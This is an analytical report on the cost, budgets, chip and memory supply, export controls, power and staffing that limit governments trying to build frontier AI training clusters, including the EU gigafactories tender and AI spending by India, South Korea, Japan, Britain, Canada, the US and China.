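Taken together, the EU's members could pay for a cluster about as easily as China. Their governments collect roughly $10.7 trillion a year, more than American governments do, and have a smaller combined deficit. But no single treasury controls this money. The EU's main budget, without the special funds outside it, is about 1 per cent of the members' income, or roughly $225 billion a year. Paying for one cluster over three years would take about 15 per cent of that budget each year, and buying a new one every year would take about 44 per cent. The budget now goes mostly to farmers and poorer regions.

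EU members could borrow the money jointly, as they have done before on this scale. During the pandemic they agreed to issue common debt for a recovery programme called NextGenerationEU. According to the IMF, the debt behind the programme's grants grew from €58 billion at the end of 2021 to €158 billion in mid-February 2023. That increase of €100 billion, in under fourteen months, is more than the price of a $100 billion cluster.

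Brookings argues that the remaining obstacles are political and legal rather than financial. It cites a 2023 IMF staff paper, which found enough investor demand for a common European bond that the EU could issue much more without raising members' overall borrowing costs. But all 27 governments must approve the EU's long-term budget and any new source of income for it, and each country must then ratify the new source of income. Opponents would probably also challenge the legal basis for common borrowing in court. The EU is due to start repaying its pandemic debt in 2028, when a new programme would need its first large payments, although Brookings expects the EU to refinance much of that debt.

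The pandemic affected every member at once, and the recovery programme paid grants to all of them. A single cluster would be built in one country, and the other 26 would have to vote for it. The EU is comparable to the United States and China in wealth, but any one government can block the agreement it needs to spend that wealth on one project.

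## What governments have budgeted so far: Europe, India and others

The EU's plan for public support of large AI data centres would cost taxpayers at most about €2 billion a year, or 0.01 per cent of the EU's GDP. The EU would spend 40 times as much if it matched the share of GDP that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. India's programme is an even smaller share of its GDP. South Korea comes closest to the wartime share, with an AI budget of about 0.3 per cent of GDP, but only about a fifth of that is for chips.

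Governments quote such figures at different stages. Money is announced when a minister names a sum in a speech or plan, committed when the government is legally bound to pay it, and spent when it leaves the treasury. Much of the announced money can go unspent.

### The EU's gigafactories

The European Commission announced its "AI gigafactories" in February 2025. The plan was to spend €20 billion on three to five sites with 100,000 AI chips each, according to BeBeez. By June, the Commission had received 76 proposals for sites in 16 member states. These were expressions of interest and did not bind the companies or the governments.

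The EU then had to create a legal basis. Regulation 2026/150, which took effect on 20 January 2026, gave the task to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), which runs Europe's shared supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, 2026). The European Commission expected to invite bids in the first quarter of the year, but the call opened on 30 July. By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites and €30 billion. The EU and its member states would provide up to €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

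The official requirements for Europe's seven AI gigafactories are lower than the minimum of 100,000 cutting-edge chips per site that Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the sites into four medium-sized and three large ones, and count chips in H100-equivalents. Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022, and one of its newer chips counts as two or more H100s.

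| Per site | Medium-sized (four sites) | Large (three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum power after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

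Member states must at least match the EU money in both phases. Companies may build larger sites than the minimum, but they get no extra EU money for doing so.

### A promise to buy computing time

The regulation allowed public bodies to support a site by paying part of the construction cost or by promising to buy computing time once the site was running. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the call uses only the second option. A group of companies raises the money, buys the chips and builds the site. The EU and the member states then pay for a guaranteed share of the computing time over five years, at a price agreed in advance. The companies can show this contract to their lenders as proof of future income.

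The public bodies pay nothing until the site has passed a technical audit and opened, which can take up to 18 months after the contract is signed. If EuroHPC JU signs the contracts in early 2027, the first payments may not come until the second half of 2028.

The EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the site's computing equipment. That cost excludes the building, general utilities and running the site, which the companies must pay for. If member states together match the EU's contribution, public purchases can reach 34 per cent. If they offer more, they must either reduce their contributions to match the EU's or meet EU state aid rules for the excess.

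The limit could keep public spending well below €10 billion. To receive the full €1 billion from the EU, a large site would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment (€1 billion ÷ 0.17). EuroHPC JU estimates that a whole site, including the building, will cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. If computing equipment makes up 65 per cent of the cost of a €5 billion site, as it does of Google's technical infrastructure spending, it costs €3.25 billion and the EU can contribute only about €550 million. A medium-sized site at the same price could still claim its full €500 million. Seven sites of these two sizes would therefore receive about €7.3 billion in public money, including the states' half.

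### How much of the €10 billion is committed

The EU has set aside €1 billion for the first phase from its current budget, which ends in 2027, and member states have to provide at least as much. The other €4 billion of EU money depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which the EU has yet to adopt, and on the creation of a successor to EuroHPC JU. The later sums are indicative, according to the tender documents. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) says that most of the public money will have to come from the 2028–2034 budget.

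About a fifth of the announced €10 billion is firm, but only in the sense that the EU has budgeted for half of that fifth and member states have signed letters promising the other half. The EU will owe the operators nothing until it signs contracts with them, and it has not yet spent any of the money on computing time.

Eighteen member states, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, signed the agreement to buy computing time jointly. Austria and the Netherlands, where groups had proposed sites in 2025, were not among them at the launch. The contributions governments have named are small. Poland's government set aside €100 million, according to Interia Biznes' *Polska zawalczy o gigafabrykę AI*, and France planned to contribute the same amount, according to Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal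 Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) puts Portugal's contribution at up to €200 million.

These are the minimum sums the rules require in the first phase, €100 million for a medium-sized site and €200 million for a large one. Spread over five years, Portugal's contribution would be about 0.013 per cent of its GDP a year. France's would be less than 0.001 per cent, although its economy is much larger.

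### The deadline and the bids

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids. The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and companies often submit bids of this size in the last few days.

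On 5 November the organisers delayed part of the call again, keeping the 3 December deadline for large sites but moving the one for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and submit their financial commitments. So more than three months after the call opened, some governments had not yet secured sums that may have been as small as €100 million.

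At least one group of companies has publicly said it will bid. Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported that Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton plan to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden and run them as a single gigafactory. The rules allow this if at least one site eventually has 75,000 H100-equivalents. They also let several states share the required national contribution, which makes it easier for small countries to take part.

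The deadline for large sites has passed, but the EU does not expect to choose the winners until around the start of 2027, so no company has a contract yet. On the day of the deadline, seven European states launched EFAI, a project to speed up AI development and reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese technology, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

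### One gigafactory and one frontier cluster

A gigafactory would cost €4 billion to €5 billion (roughly $5 billion to $6 billion), about a twentieth as much as a $100 billion cluster. All seven together would cost about $35 billion, slightly less than a single one-gigawatt data centre at 2026 prices.

The sites' combined minimum power after expansion is 930 megawatts, almost the same as Colossus 2 had in June 2026. Their combined minimum computing capacity is 600,000 H100-equivalents, only 40 per cent of Colossus 2's. The sites would probably exceed that minimum, because current chips do more work per watt than the H100 and the tender rewards companies for using the newest ones. A 150-megawatt site with as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2 would hold about 240,000 H100-equivalents.

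A large gigafactory could repeat a 2025 frontier training run such as Grok 4's. This would take about 145 days with the minimum 100,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 per cent of their peak, or about 60 days with 240,000. But the computation used in frontier runs is growing fivefold a year, and the first sites may not open until the second half of 2028. If they meet only the opening minimum, they will start with 25,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. Companies get up to 12 months to expand them once the later funding is available, so many of the full-sized sites may not be ready until 2029.

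The public bodies would also control only part of the site. They could pay for at most 34 per cent of the equipment, and would probably get a smaller share of the computing time, because the price of that time also has to cover the building, electricity and the owners' profit. In the first contract for a large site, 40 per cent of the time they buy is for ready-made AI services, such as access to existing models. If they had 34 per cent of a 100,000-chip site and used 60 per cent of that for training, the computation used to train Grok 4 would take them almost two years, more than twice the roughly nine months that a training run can sensibly last.

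They could finish sooner by using the whole site for a few months and giving up their share for the rest of the year. The operator must offer a single large block of capacity for training big models, but only on a "best-efforts basis", so other customers' work could come first. Those customers may include American cloud companies. The EU wants to depend on these companies less, but Open Future points out that they are among the most likely to have enough demand to make the sites profitable.

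The Commission expects the gigafactories, together with the EU's 19 smaller AI factories, to more than double the bloc's AI computing capacity, according to Quartz (2026). The gigafactories would give companies and researchers more machines for training and running moderately sized models. EuroHPC JU expects them to be spread across at least seven countries, which suits that purpose, but a government that wanted one frontier model would put as much of the €30 billion as possible into a single site.

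### India

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion, or $1.1 billion) over five years. Less than half of the budget is for computing. The rest pays for datasets, training courses, support for start-ups and other work.

The mission offers access to more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips most often used for AI. Private data centre companies own them, and the government pays up to 40 per cent of the hire charge for approved users. The GPUs are of several types, but even if each roughly matched an H100, the total would be about 2.5 per cent of Colossus 2. They are also divided among several companies, so nobody can use them all for one training run.

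In 2025 India's government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build an Indian language model and allotted it 4,096 H100s for six months. At 40 per cent of peak speed, these chips could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4 but only a twentieth of what was used to train Grok 4.

India's estimates of spending on the IndiaAI Mission have fallen far below the amounts it first budgeted. Each February, the government publishes a budget for the coming year and a revised estimate of spending in the current one. It cut the mission's figure from about ₹552 crore to ₹173 crore for 2024–25, and from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore for 2025–26. For 2026–27 it budgeted ₹1,000 crore, half the previous year's original budget.

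If the mission spends all of that, it will have used about ₹1,970 crore in three years, or 19 per cent of its five-year total. To spend the rest, it would need to spend about ₹4,200 crore a year in the last two years, more than five times the revised figure for 2025–26. Part of the underspending may arise because a subsidy for hiring chips costs the government nothing until someone hires them. Still, the underspending suggests that money was not the mission's main constraint, because the mission could not use what it already had.

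India has approved ₹1.27 trillion (₹1.27 lakh crore, or about $13 billion) for semiconductors, a related industry. This is 12 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year total and about 0.3 per cent of one year's GDP. The government may again pay out the money more slowly than planned, but the approval shows that India can budget this much for a technology programme.

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced a second phase, AI Mission 2.0, at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. As with the first phase, the figures that matter for a treasury are the amount the cabinet approves and then the yearly budgets.

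### South Korea, Japan, Britain and Canada

South Korea's 2026 budget provides about ₩10 trillion ($7 billion) for AI, three times as much as the year before. That is about 0.3 per cent of GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's peak share. Much of it goes to robotics, training people and helping companies adopt AI. Around ₩2.1 trillion, or 0.07 per cent of GDP, is for about 15,000 advanced GPUs for domestic developers and researchers. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that it would supply South Korea with more than 260,000 chips. The government is to take about 50,000 of them, and Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver are to take most of the rest.

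Japan's industry ministry planned to spend about ¥1.23 trillion on chips and AI in the year from April 2026. Most of this supports the semiconductor industry. About ¥387 billion ($2.5 billion), or 0.06 per cent of GDP, is for AI itself, including Japanese language models and AI for robots.

In 2024 Britain's newly elected Labour government cancelled £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had promised them without funding them. The next year it revived the supercomputer with up to £750 million. Its June 2025 spending review provided £2 billion for its AI plan, which is about 0.02 per cent of GDP a year over four years.

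Canada announced C$2 billion for computing in its 2024 budget, or about 0.01 per cent of GDP a year over five years. The 2025 budget promised C$926 million for public AI infrastructure, but the government had already set aside C$800 million of that, so adding the two budget figures would count that C$800 million twice.

### The United States and China

Stargate, the largest American AI programme launched by a president, is privately funded. President Trump presented it at the White House in January 2025 as a plan to invest $500 billion. The initial investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi and the only one of the four investing public money.

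Direct federal spending is much smaller. The White House asked Congress for about $3.3 billion for civilian AI research in 2025, or 0.01 per cent of GDP. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but most of that was for drones and other vehicles, and little would go towards training a general-purpose model. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Even if it paid the full $800 million in one year, that would be about 0.002 per cent of GDP.

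In 2021 a US national commission on AI and security recommended raising spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and a bipartisan group of senators repeated the target in 2024. That is about 0.1 per cent of GDP, which the United States could easily afford, but Congress did not approve anything close to it.

China's central government usually invests through funds that buy shares in companies. In early 2025 it set up a national AI fund of about ¥60 billion ($8 billion). If the fund invested all its money over five years, it would spend about 0.008 per cent of GDP a year. A separate semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has ¥344 billion, or about 0.05 per cent of GDP a year if also invested over five years. Part of the money in both funds comes from state banks and companies, so not all of it would appear in the official budget.

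These funds are only a small part of China's public support for AI. Local governments subsidise data centres and electricity, and state-owned telecoms companies build their own large clusters. The central government figures are therefore a minimum, and comparing them directly with South Korea's budget would greatly understate China's effort.

### The budgets as shares of GDP

The table shows each programme's yearly cost, calculated by spreading its total evenly over its planned period. The Chinese fund's total is spread over an assumed period of five years.

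| Programme | Stage | Cost per year | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories, first phase, with states' contributions | set aside, contracts not signed | $0.5 billion | 0.002% |
| EU gigafactories, both phases, with states' contributions | mostly announced | up to $2.3 billion | 0.01% |
| IndiaAI Mission, five-year total | approved | $0.2 billion | 0.005% |
| IndiaAI Mission, 2026–27 | budgeted | $0.1 billion | 0.003% |
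| South Korea, all AI, 2026 | budgeted | $7 billion | 0.3% |
| South Korea, GPUs only, 2026 | budgeted | $1.4 billion | 0.07% |
| Japan, AI without chip industry, 2026–27 | budgeted | $2.5 billion | 0.06% |
| Britain, AI plan, four years | budgeted | $0.7 billion | 0.02% |
| Canada, computing, five years | announced | $0.3 billion | 0.01% |
| United States, civilian AI research, 2025 | requested | $3.3 billion | 0.01% |
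| China, national AI fund | capital pledged | $1.7 billion | 0.008% |

None of these programmes would cover the estimated $15 billion to $25 billion a year needed to match Anthropic's research computing. South Korea's whole AI budget comes closest, at a quarter to a half of that amount.

### Inability or choice

The United States, China and the EU as a whole have chosen to budget so little. Each could buy a $100 billion cluster with an ordinary budget change of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP. The EU's plan uses a fiftieth of that limit, even if all the announced money arrives. The United States has the least reason to pay because its companies already build the world's largest clusters with private money.

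South Korea's budget is good evidence that other medium-sized states could spend more on AI. The country tripled its AI spending in one year, reaching 0.3 per cent of GDP in peacetime. The same share would be about $13 billion a year each for Japan and Britain, slightly less than Anthropic spends on research computing. For the EU it would be $68 billion a year, enough to pay for a $100 billion cluster in about a year and a half.

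However, the EU's difficulty is partly institutional. Its current budget, which runs until 2027, has little room for new programmes, and national governments needed extra months to approve modest contributions. Joint borrowing would get round this, but every government would have to agree to it.

The answer is less clear for a country that could not afford a frontier programme. A $100 billion cluster would take almost a third of Portugal's yearly GDP, so its €200 million doesn't show how much it would like to have one. India is between these cases. It could raise its AI budget many times over, as its semiconductor programme shows, but it could not afford a new $100 billion cluster every year.

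Half the money needed for a frontier run pays for a model behind the frontier, so a government that cannot afford the full price may sensibly spend a small sum on access for its researchers and businesses instead of a large sum on a lesser model. Most of these programmes were designed to provide such access. Governments were willing to pay much less for that than most of them could raise for a frontier model if they decided they needed one.

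## What money alone does not buy: chips, power and permission

Even with $100 billion in hand, a government could not get a frontier cluster quickly. It would need a little over 4 million H100-equivalents, nearly a fifth of the computing power Nvidia is likely to ship in 2026, and memory makers have already promised much of their future output to other buyers. It would then wait two years or more for the site to open, and in some countries it would need a licence from the US government. The United States can get most of what it needs on its own authority. China could build without anyone's permission, but its own chips would give it less than a third as much computing power for the money.

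### Chips and memory

Few companies work at each stage of making an AI chip. Nvidia designs most of the leading processors, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML that print the finest circuit patterns. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to each processor and supply data fast enough to keep it busy. Almost all HBM comes from two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron.

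Memory is especially scarce. SK hynix expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 and has long-term agreements covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Evertiq, *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030*, 2026). Samsung expects a worse shortage in 2027 than in 2026 and is moving 60 to 70 per cent of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). Micron has customer agreements worth $100 billion (Li, *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*, 2026).

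Most of the buyers of memory chips are companies a government would be competing with. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) describes AI and cloud companies signing three- to five-year contracts as prices surge. Even Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of next year's flagship chip because of cost and short supply, according to an Epoch AI study of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. The study assumes that Nvidia uses 52 per cent of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2026. On that basis, a $100 billion cluster would need nearly a tenth of a year's world HBM production.

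A new buyer can wait or pay more. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's yearly output to grow from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, so waiting would make the order easier to fill. In 2028 the cluster would take only about 4 per cent of the year's output, but it would also be much further behind the world's largest cluster in size.

A rich state could pay more. Its $50 billion a year would add about 7 per cent to what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, enough to raise prices somewhat but not to overwhelm the market. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an estimate that computing equipment makes up 80 per cent of the upfront cost of current AI data centres, compared with Google's 65 per cent. If that equipment became a fifth more expensive, the cluster would cost $13 billion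 to $16 billion more. A long contract would secure supply but might fix the price near its peak, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility that memory makers will eventually build too much capacity.

The US government could also use the Defense Production Act to give its order the "DX" priority that the 2024 commission proposed. That would help with Nvidia and Micron, but American law cannot bind factories in Taiwan or South Korea.

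### Permission to buy

The US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States, because making them depends on American technology. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licences, which can depend on who owns the buyer as well as where the chips go. In May 2026 guidance, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licences to supply companies with Chinese headquarters or parent companies, even when the chips were going to another country.

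Washington has also relaxed some of its rules. Until January 2026, it refused by default to license sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, it now considers applications case by case if the exporter can show that American buyers have enough supply and that the chips have passed independent testing in the United States. The American think tank CFR calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Washington can still refuse any application, and it can change the policy again.

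Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing time over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company in Shanghai could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips it could not import.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of this route. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent the use of remote access through third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries elsewhere.

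The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so it scores about 16,000. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the chips over several linked sites, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips. BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January and could still revise it.

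The rule also affects governments that want to build their own clusters. It adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It restores earlier requirements for a longer list of countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. A state that rented out part of its cluster to recover some of its costs would need American permission before letting Chinese tenants use more than the threshold amount.

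Germany, France, Britain, Japan, South Korea and India are not on these lists. But in January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026. A cluster takes longer to build than American policy took to change, so a government that needs no licence when it starts construction could need one by the time it orders the chips.

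### What Chinese chips can replace

China can easily afford a $100 billion cluster but cannot count on buying the chips for it abroad. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is roughly half as fast as the four-year-old H100.

Much of this output also depends on foreign parts. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before American controls on that memory took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of this year's Huawei chips use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese factories could supply, but Huawei designed those chips to run models, not train them.

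Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that has 81,000 H100-equivalents and uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment. The centre has cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $24,000 for a $100 billion cluster at 2026 American prices. At Horinger's price, $100 billion would buy about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026. Newer Chinese chips would probably not narrow the gap much. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, and calculates that Nvidia's B300 performs 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar.

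China could still train a large model on its own hardware. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, Horinger would need about six months to repeat Grok 4's training run. All the chips Huawei produces in 2026, running together for 100 days, could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is six times what Grok 4 needed and roughly level with the frontier trend in August 2026. But it would leave none of those chips for other Chinese users, and many of them are poorly suited to training.

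Huawei's software is another obstacle. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years, but thought they could use domestic ones at extra cost.

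Spending more would not soon remove the limits on supply. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its yearly output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Smuggling memory on a large scale could raise that to 11 per cent, but Epoch AI considers the amount required implausible. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be enough for several clusters of the size $100 billion buys in America today, but the largest clusters would be much bigger by then.

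### Power and construction time

A government that has ordered chips also needs a site with enough power to run them. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, measured from the first visible land clearing until the whole facility can draw a gigawatt. It based the estimate on satellite images, permits and company statements for large American projects. The estimate excludes the time spent finding land and obtaining permits before work begins, so a government starting with only a budget should expect to wait longer.

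Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared ten countries, using completed and announced projects to estimate the time from approval until the first chips run. The typical wait is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The estimates are uncertain, especially for the UAE, because they do not include the effects of the war with Iran.

In a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay costs about $550 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. Most of the loss from a delay comes from customers paying later, since the site would earn nearly $200 million a month once running at full capacity.

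A government without customers would lose less money, and it could put off buying the chips, which usually arrive near the end of construction. But it would fall further behind. If frontier training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest training run will use 11 times as much computation after 18 months, the difference between the American and German estimates.

The longest delays usually come from the electricity grid. In North America, large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five. In Britain, some power suppliers have faced waits of ten years or more to connect to the grid. South Korea's main new power line from its east coast to the capital region is eight years behind schedule. Companies in a hurry install gas turbines on site, as xAI did at its first Colossus data center, but the largest turbines now take two to three years or more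 to arrive. GE Vernova, one of the main manufacturers, is sold out through 2028.

Governments have more control over these delays than over the supply of chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute much of the difference between countries to permits and grid rules. The UAE can order its state-owned utilities to put AI sites first, France has prepared sites in advance, and Britain hopes its "AI Growth Zones" will shorten grid connection times by up to five years. A government that treated its cluster as a national priority could probably beat its country's typical time, although it would still need transformers and turbines.

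### Staff

Research staff probably account for a smaller share of development costs now than the 29 to 49 per cent that Cottier and colleagues estimated for older models, because spending on computing has grown quickly. A public programme employing 1,000 researchers and engineers at an average cost of $1 million a year would spend $1 billion a year on staff, a small addition to the $15 billion to $25 billion needed to match Anthropic's research computing.

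Ordinary US federal salaries stop at a little under $200,000 a year, while leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares. Governments can get round this limit by hiring an outside organisation, as the United States did when it hired the University of California to run Los Alamos. The EU's gigafactories similarly leave recruitment to the companies that operate them. The state then pays market rates indirectly, but the people who know how to train the model work for someone else and can leave.

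A new programme would also need people who have managed very large training runs, and few people outside the frontier companies have. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most states can neither control where such people work nor train models at the leaders' pace.

### Which states could act alone

No state controls every input. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write of the whole supply chain, from minerals to research institutions, that "no single country has all of these."

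The United States comes closest to self-sufficiency in AI computing. It had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, its companies design the leading chips, and its government decides who else may buy them. It needs no foreign licence to train a model on hardware already in the country. To keep expanding its computing capacity, however, it depends on chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on Dutch chipmaking machines. Those governments have strong reasons to keep selling to America, so a war over Taiwan is a greater danger to its supply than a refusal to sell.

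China is the only other state that could go ahead against American wishes. It generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States and has enough power and land for every chip it can make. It could build a large cluster from Huawei chips, but it would need American permission, or smuggled hardware, to match the biggest American sites this decade.

The other states that could raise the money would all depend on American consent. The UAE has the cash and can provide power quickly, but it needs licences for its chips. Iran also struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026. Germany, France, Britain, Japan and India can buy chips more freely for now, although the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June showed how quickly the US government can cut off allies. South Korea has the most to bargain with, because Nvidia cannot make its best chips without the kind of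 memory that Samsung and SK hynix produce. But withholding that memory would lose South Korean companies a lot of revenue. SK hynix alone took in $78.3 billion in its latest quarter (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

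## How long a state could keep paying as costs rise

If training costs keep rising at their recent rate, the United States could match the research computing of a leading AI company for about 20 months before the yearly bill passed 0.5 per cent of its GDP. Germany could do so for three months, and South Korea's bill would exceed that share from the start. Costs will probably rise more slowly within a few years, but most states would have passed the limit by then. States could spend far less by training models a year or so behind the leaders, if such models were good enough for the purpose.

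### The keeping-up formula

Suppose that staying at the frontier costs C dollars this year, and that this cost grows by a factor of g every year. After t years the bill is C × gᵗ. A state with a GDP of Y that will spend at most a share s of it can pay up to sY a year, so it has to stop when C × gᵗ reaches sY. Solving for t gives the number of years it can keep up:

*t = ln(sY ÷ C) ÷ ln(g)*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and sY ÷ C is how many times the state could pay today's bill. If sY ÷ C is below 1, the result is negative and the state cannot afford even the first year.

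The table sets C at $20 billion, the middle of the estimated range for matching Anthropic's research computing. It uses the 3.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth rates that researchers have estimated for the cost of final training runs. The higher rate also fits the growth of total compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. As before, the spending limits are 0.5 per cent of GDP for a normal budget change and 2.5 per cent for wartime priority.

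| State and limit | Most it would pay per year | Years at 3.5-fold growth | Years at 2.4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 0.5% | $163 billion | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| United States, 2.5% | $815 billion | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| Germany, 0.5% | $28 billion | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Germany, 2.5% | $138 billion | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| South Korea, 0.5% | $11 billion | cannot start | cannot start |
| South Korea, 2.5% | $55 billion | 0.8 | 1.2 |

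In the first row, $163 billion is about 8.15 times the bill. If the bill grows 3.5-fold each year, it will reach $163 billion in about 1.7 years (ln 8.15 / ln 3.5 = 2.10 / 1.25).

Having a larger economy does little to extend how long a state can keep paying. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, an economy ten times larger can keep up for only about 1.8 more years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3.5). At 2.4-fold growth, it gains about 2.6 years. Being willing to spend a larger share also adds little time. A government that doubled the share it was willing to spend would gain less than seven months at the faster rate, and one that moved from the normal limit to the wartime limit would gain 15 months.

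Errors in the starting figures matter little for the same reason. If the true cost were $25 billion instead of $15 billion, every state would have to stop paying only five months sooner. The formula treats GDP as fixed, but in the first row, economic growth of 4 per cent a year would let the United States keep paying for only about three more weeks.

### Whether costs can keep rising this fast

The result depends heavily on g, and there is good reason to think that 3.5 is too high for the long run. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of all the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because each dollar also buys about 49 per cent more performance every year, total spending on chips must have grown more slowly:

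*2.5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 1.7*

The 49 per cent figure is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 36 to 66 per cent, which would put the growth in spending between 1.5-fold and 1.8-fold. Its estimates of actual purchases rose 1.6-fold after inflation, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, which is within that range.

Investment has grown faster than that in 2026. Fitzgerald found that capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was 84 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, a rise of 106 per cent, and growth to slow to 60 per cent in 2027. These figures include buildings and other equipment as well as chips. Growth over two years is closer to the trend. Chang (2026), in *AI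 spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reported that the four largest American spenders would invest nearly three times as much in 2026 as in 2024, which is growth of about 1.7 times a year.

The cost of frontier training can outgrow total spending only while the leading developers take a rising share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15 to 20 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. In its example, two companies that start with 20 per cent and expand their computing power a third faster than the world total reach 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as total supply.

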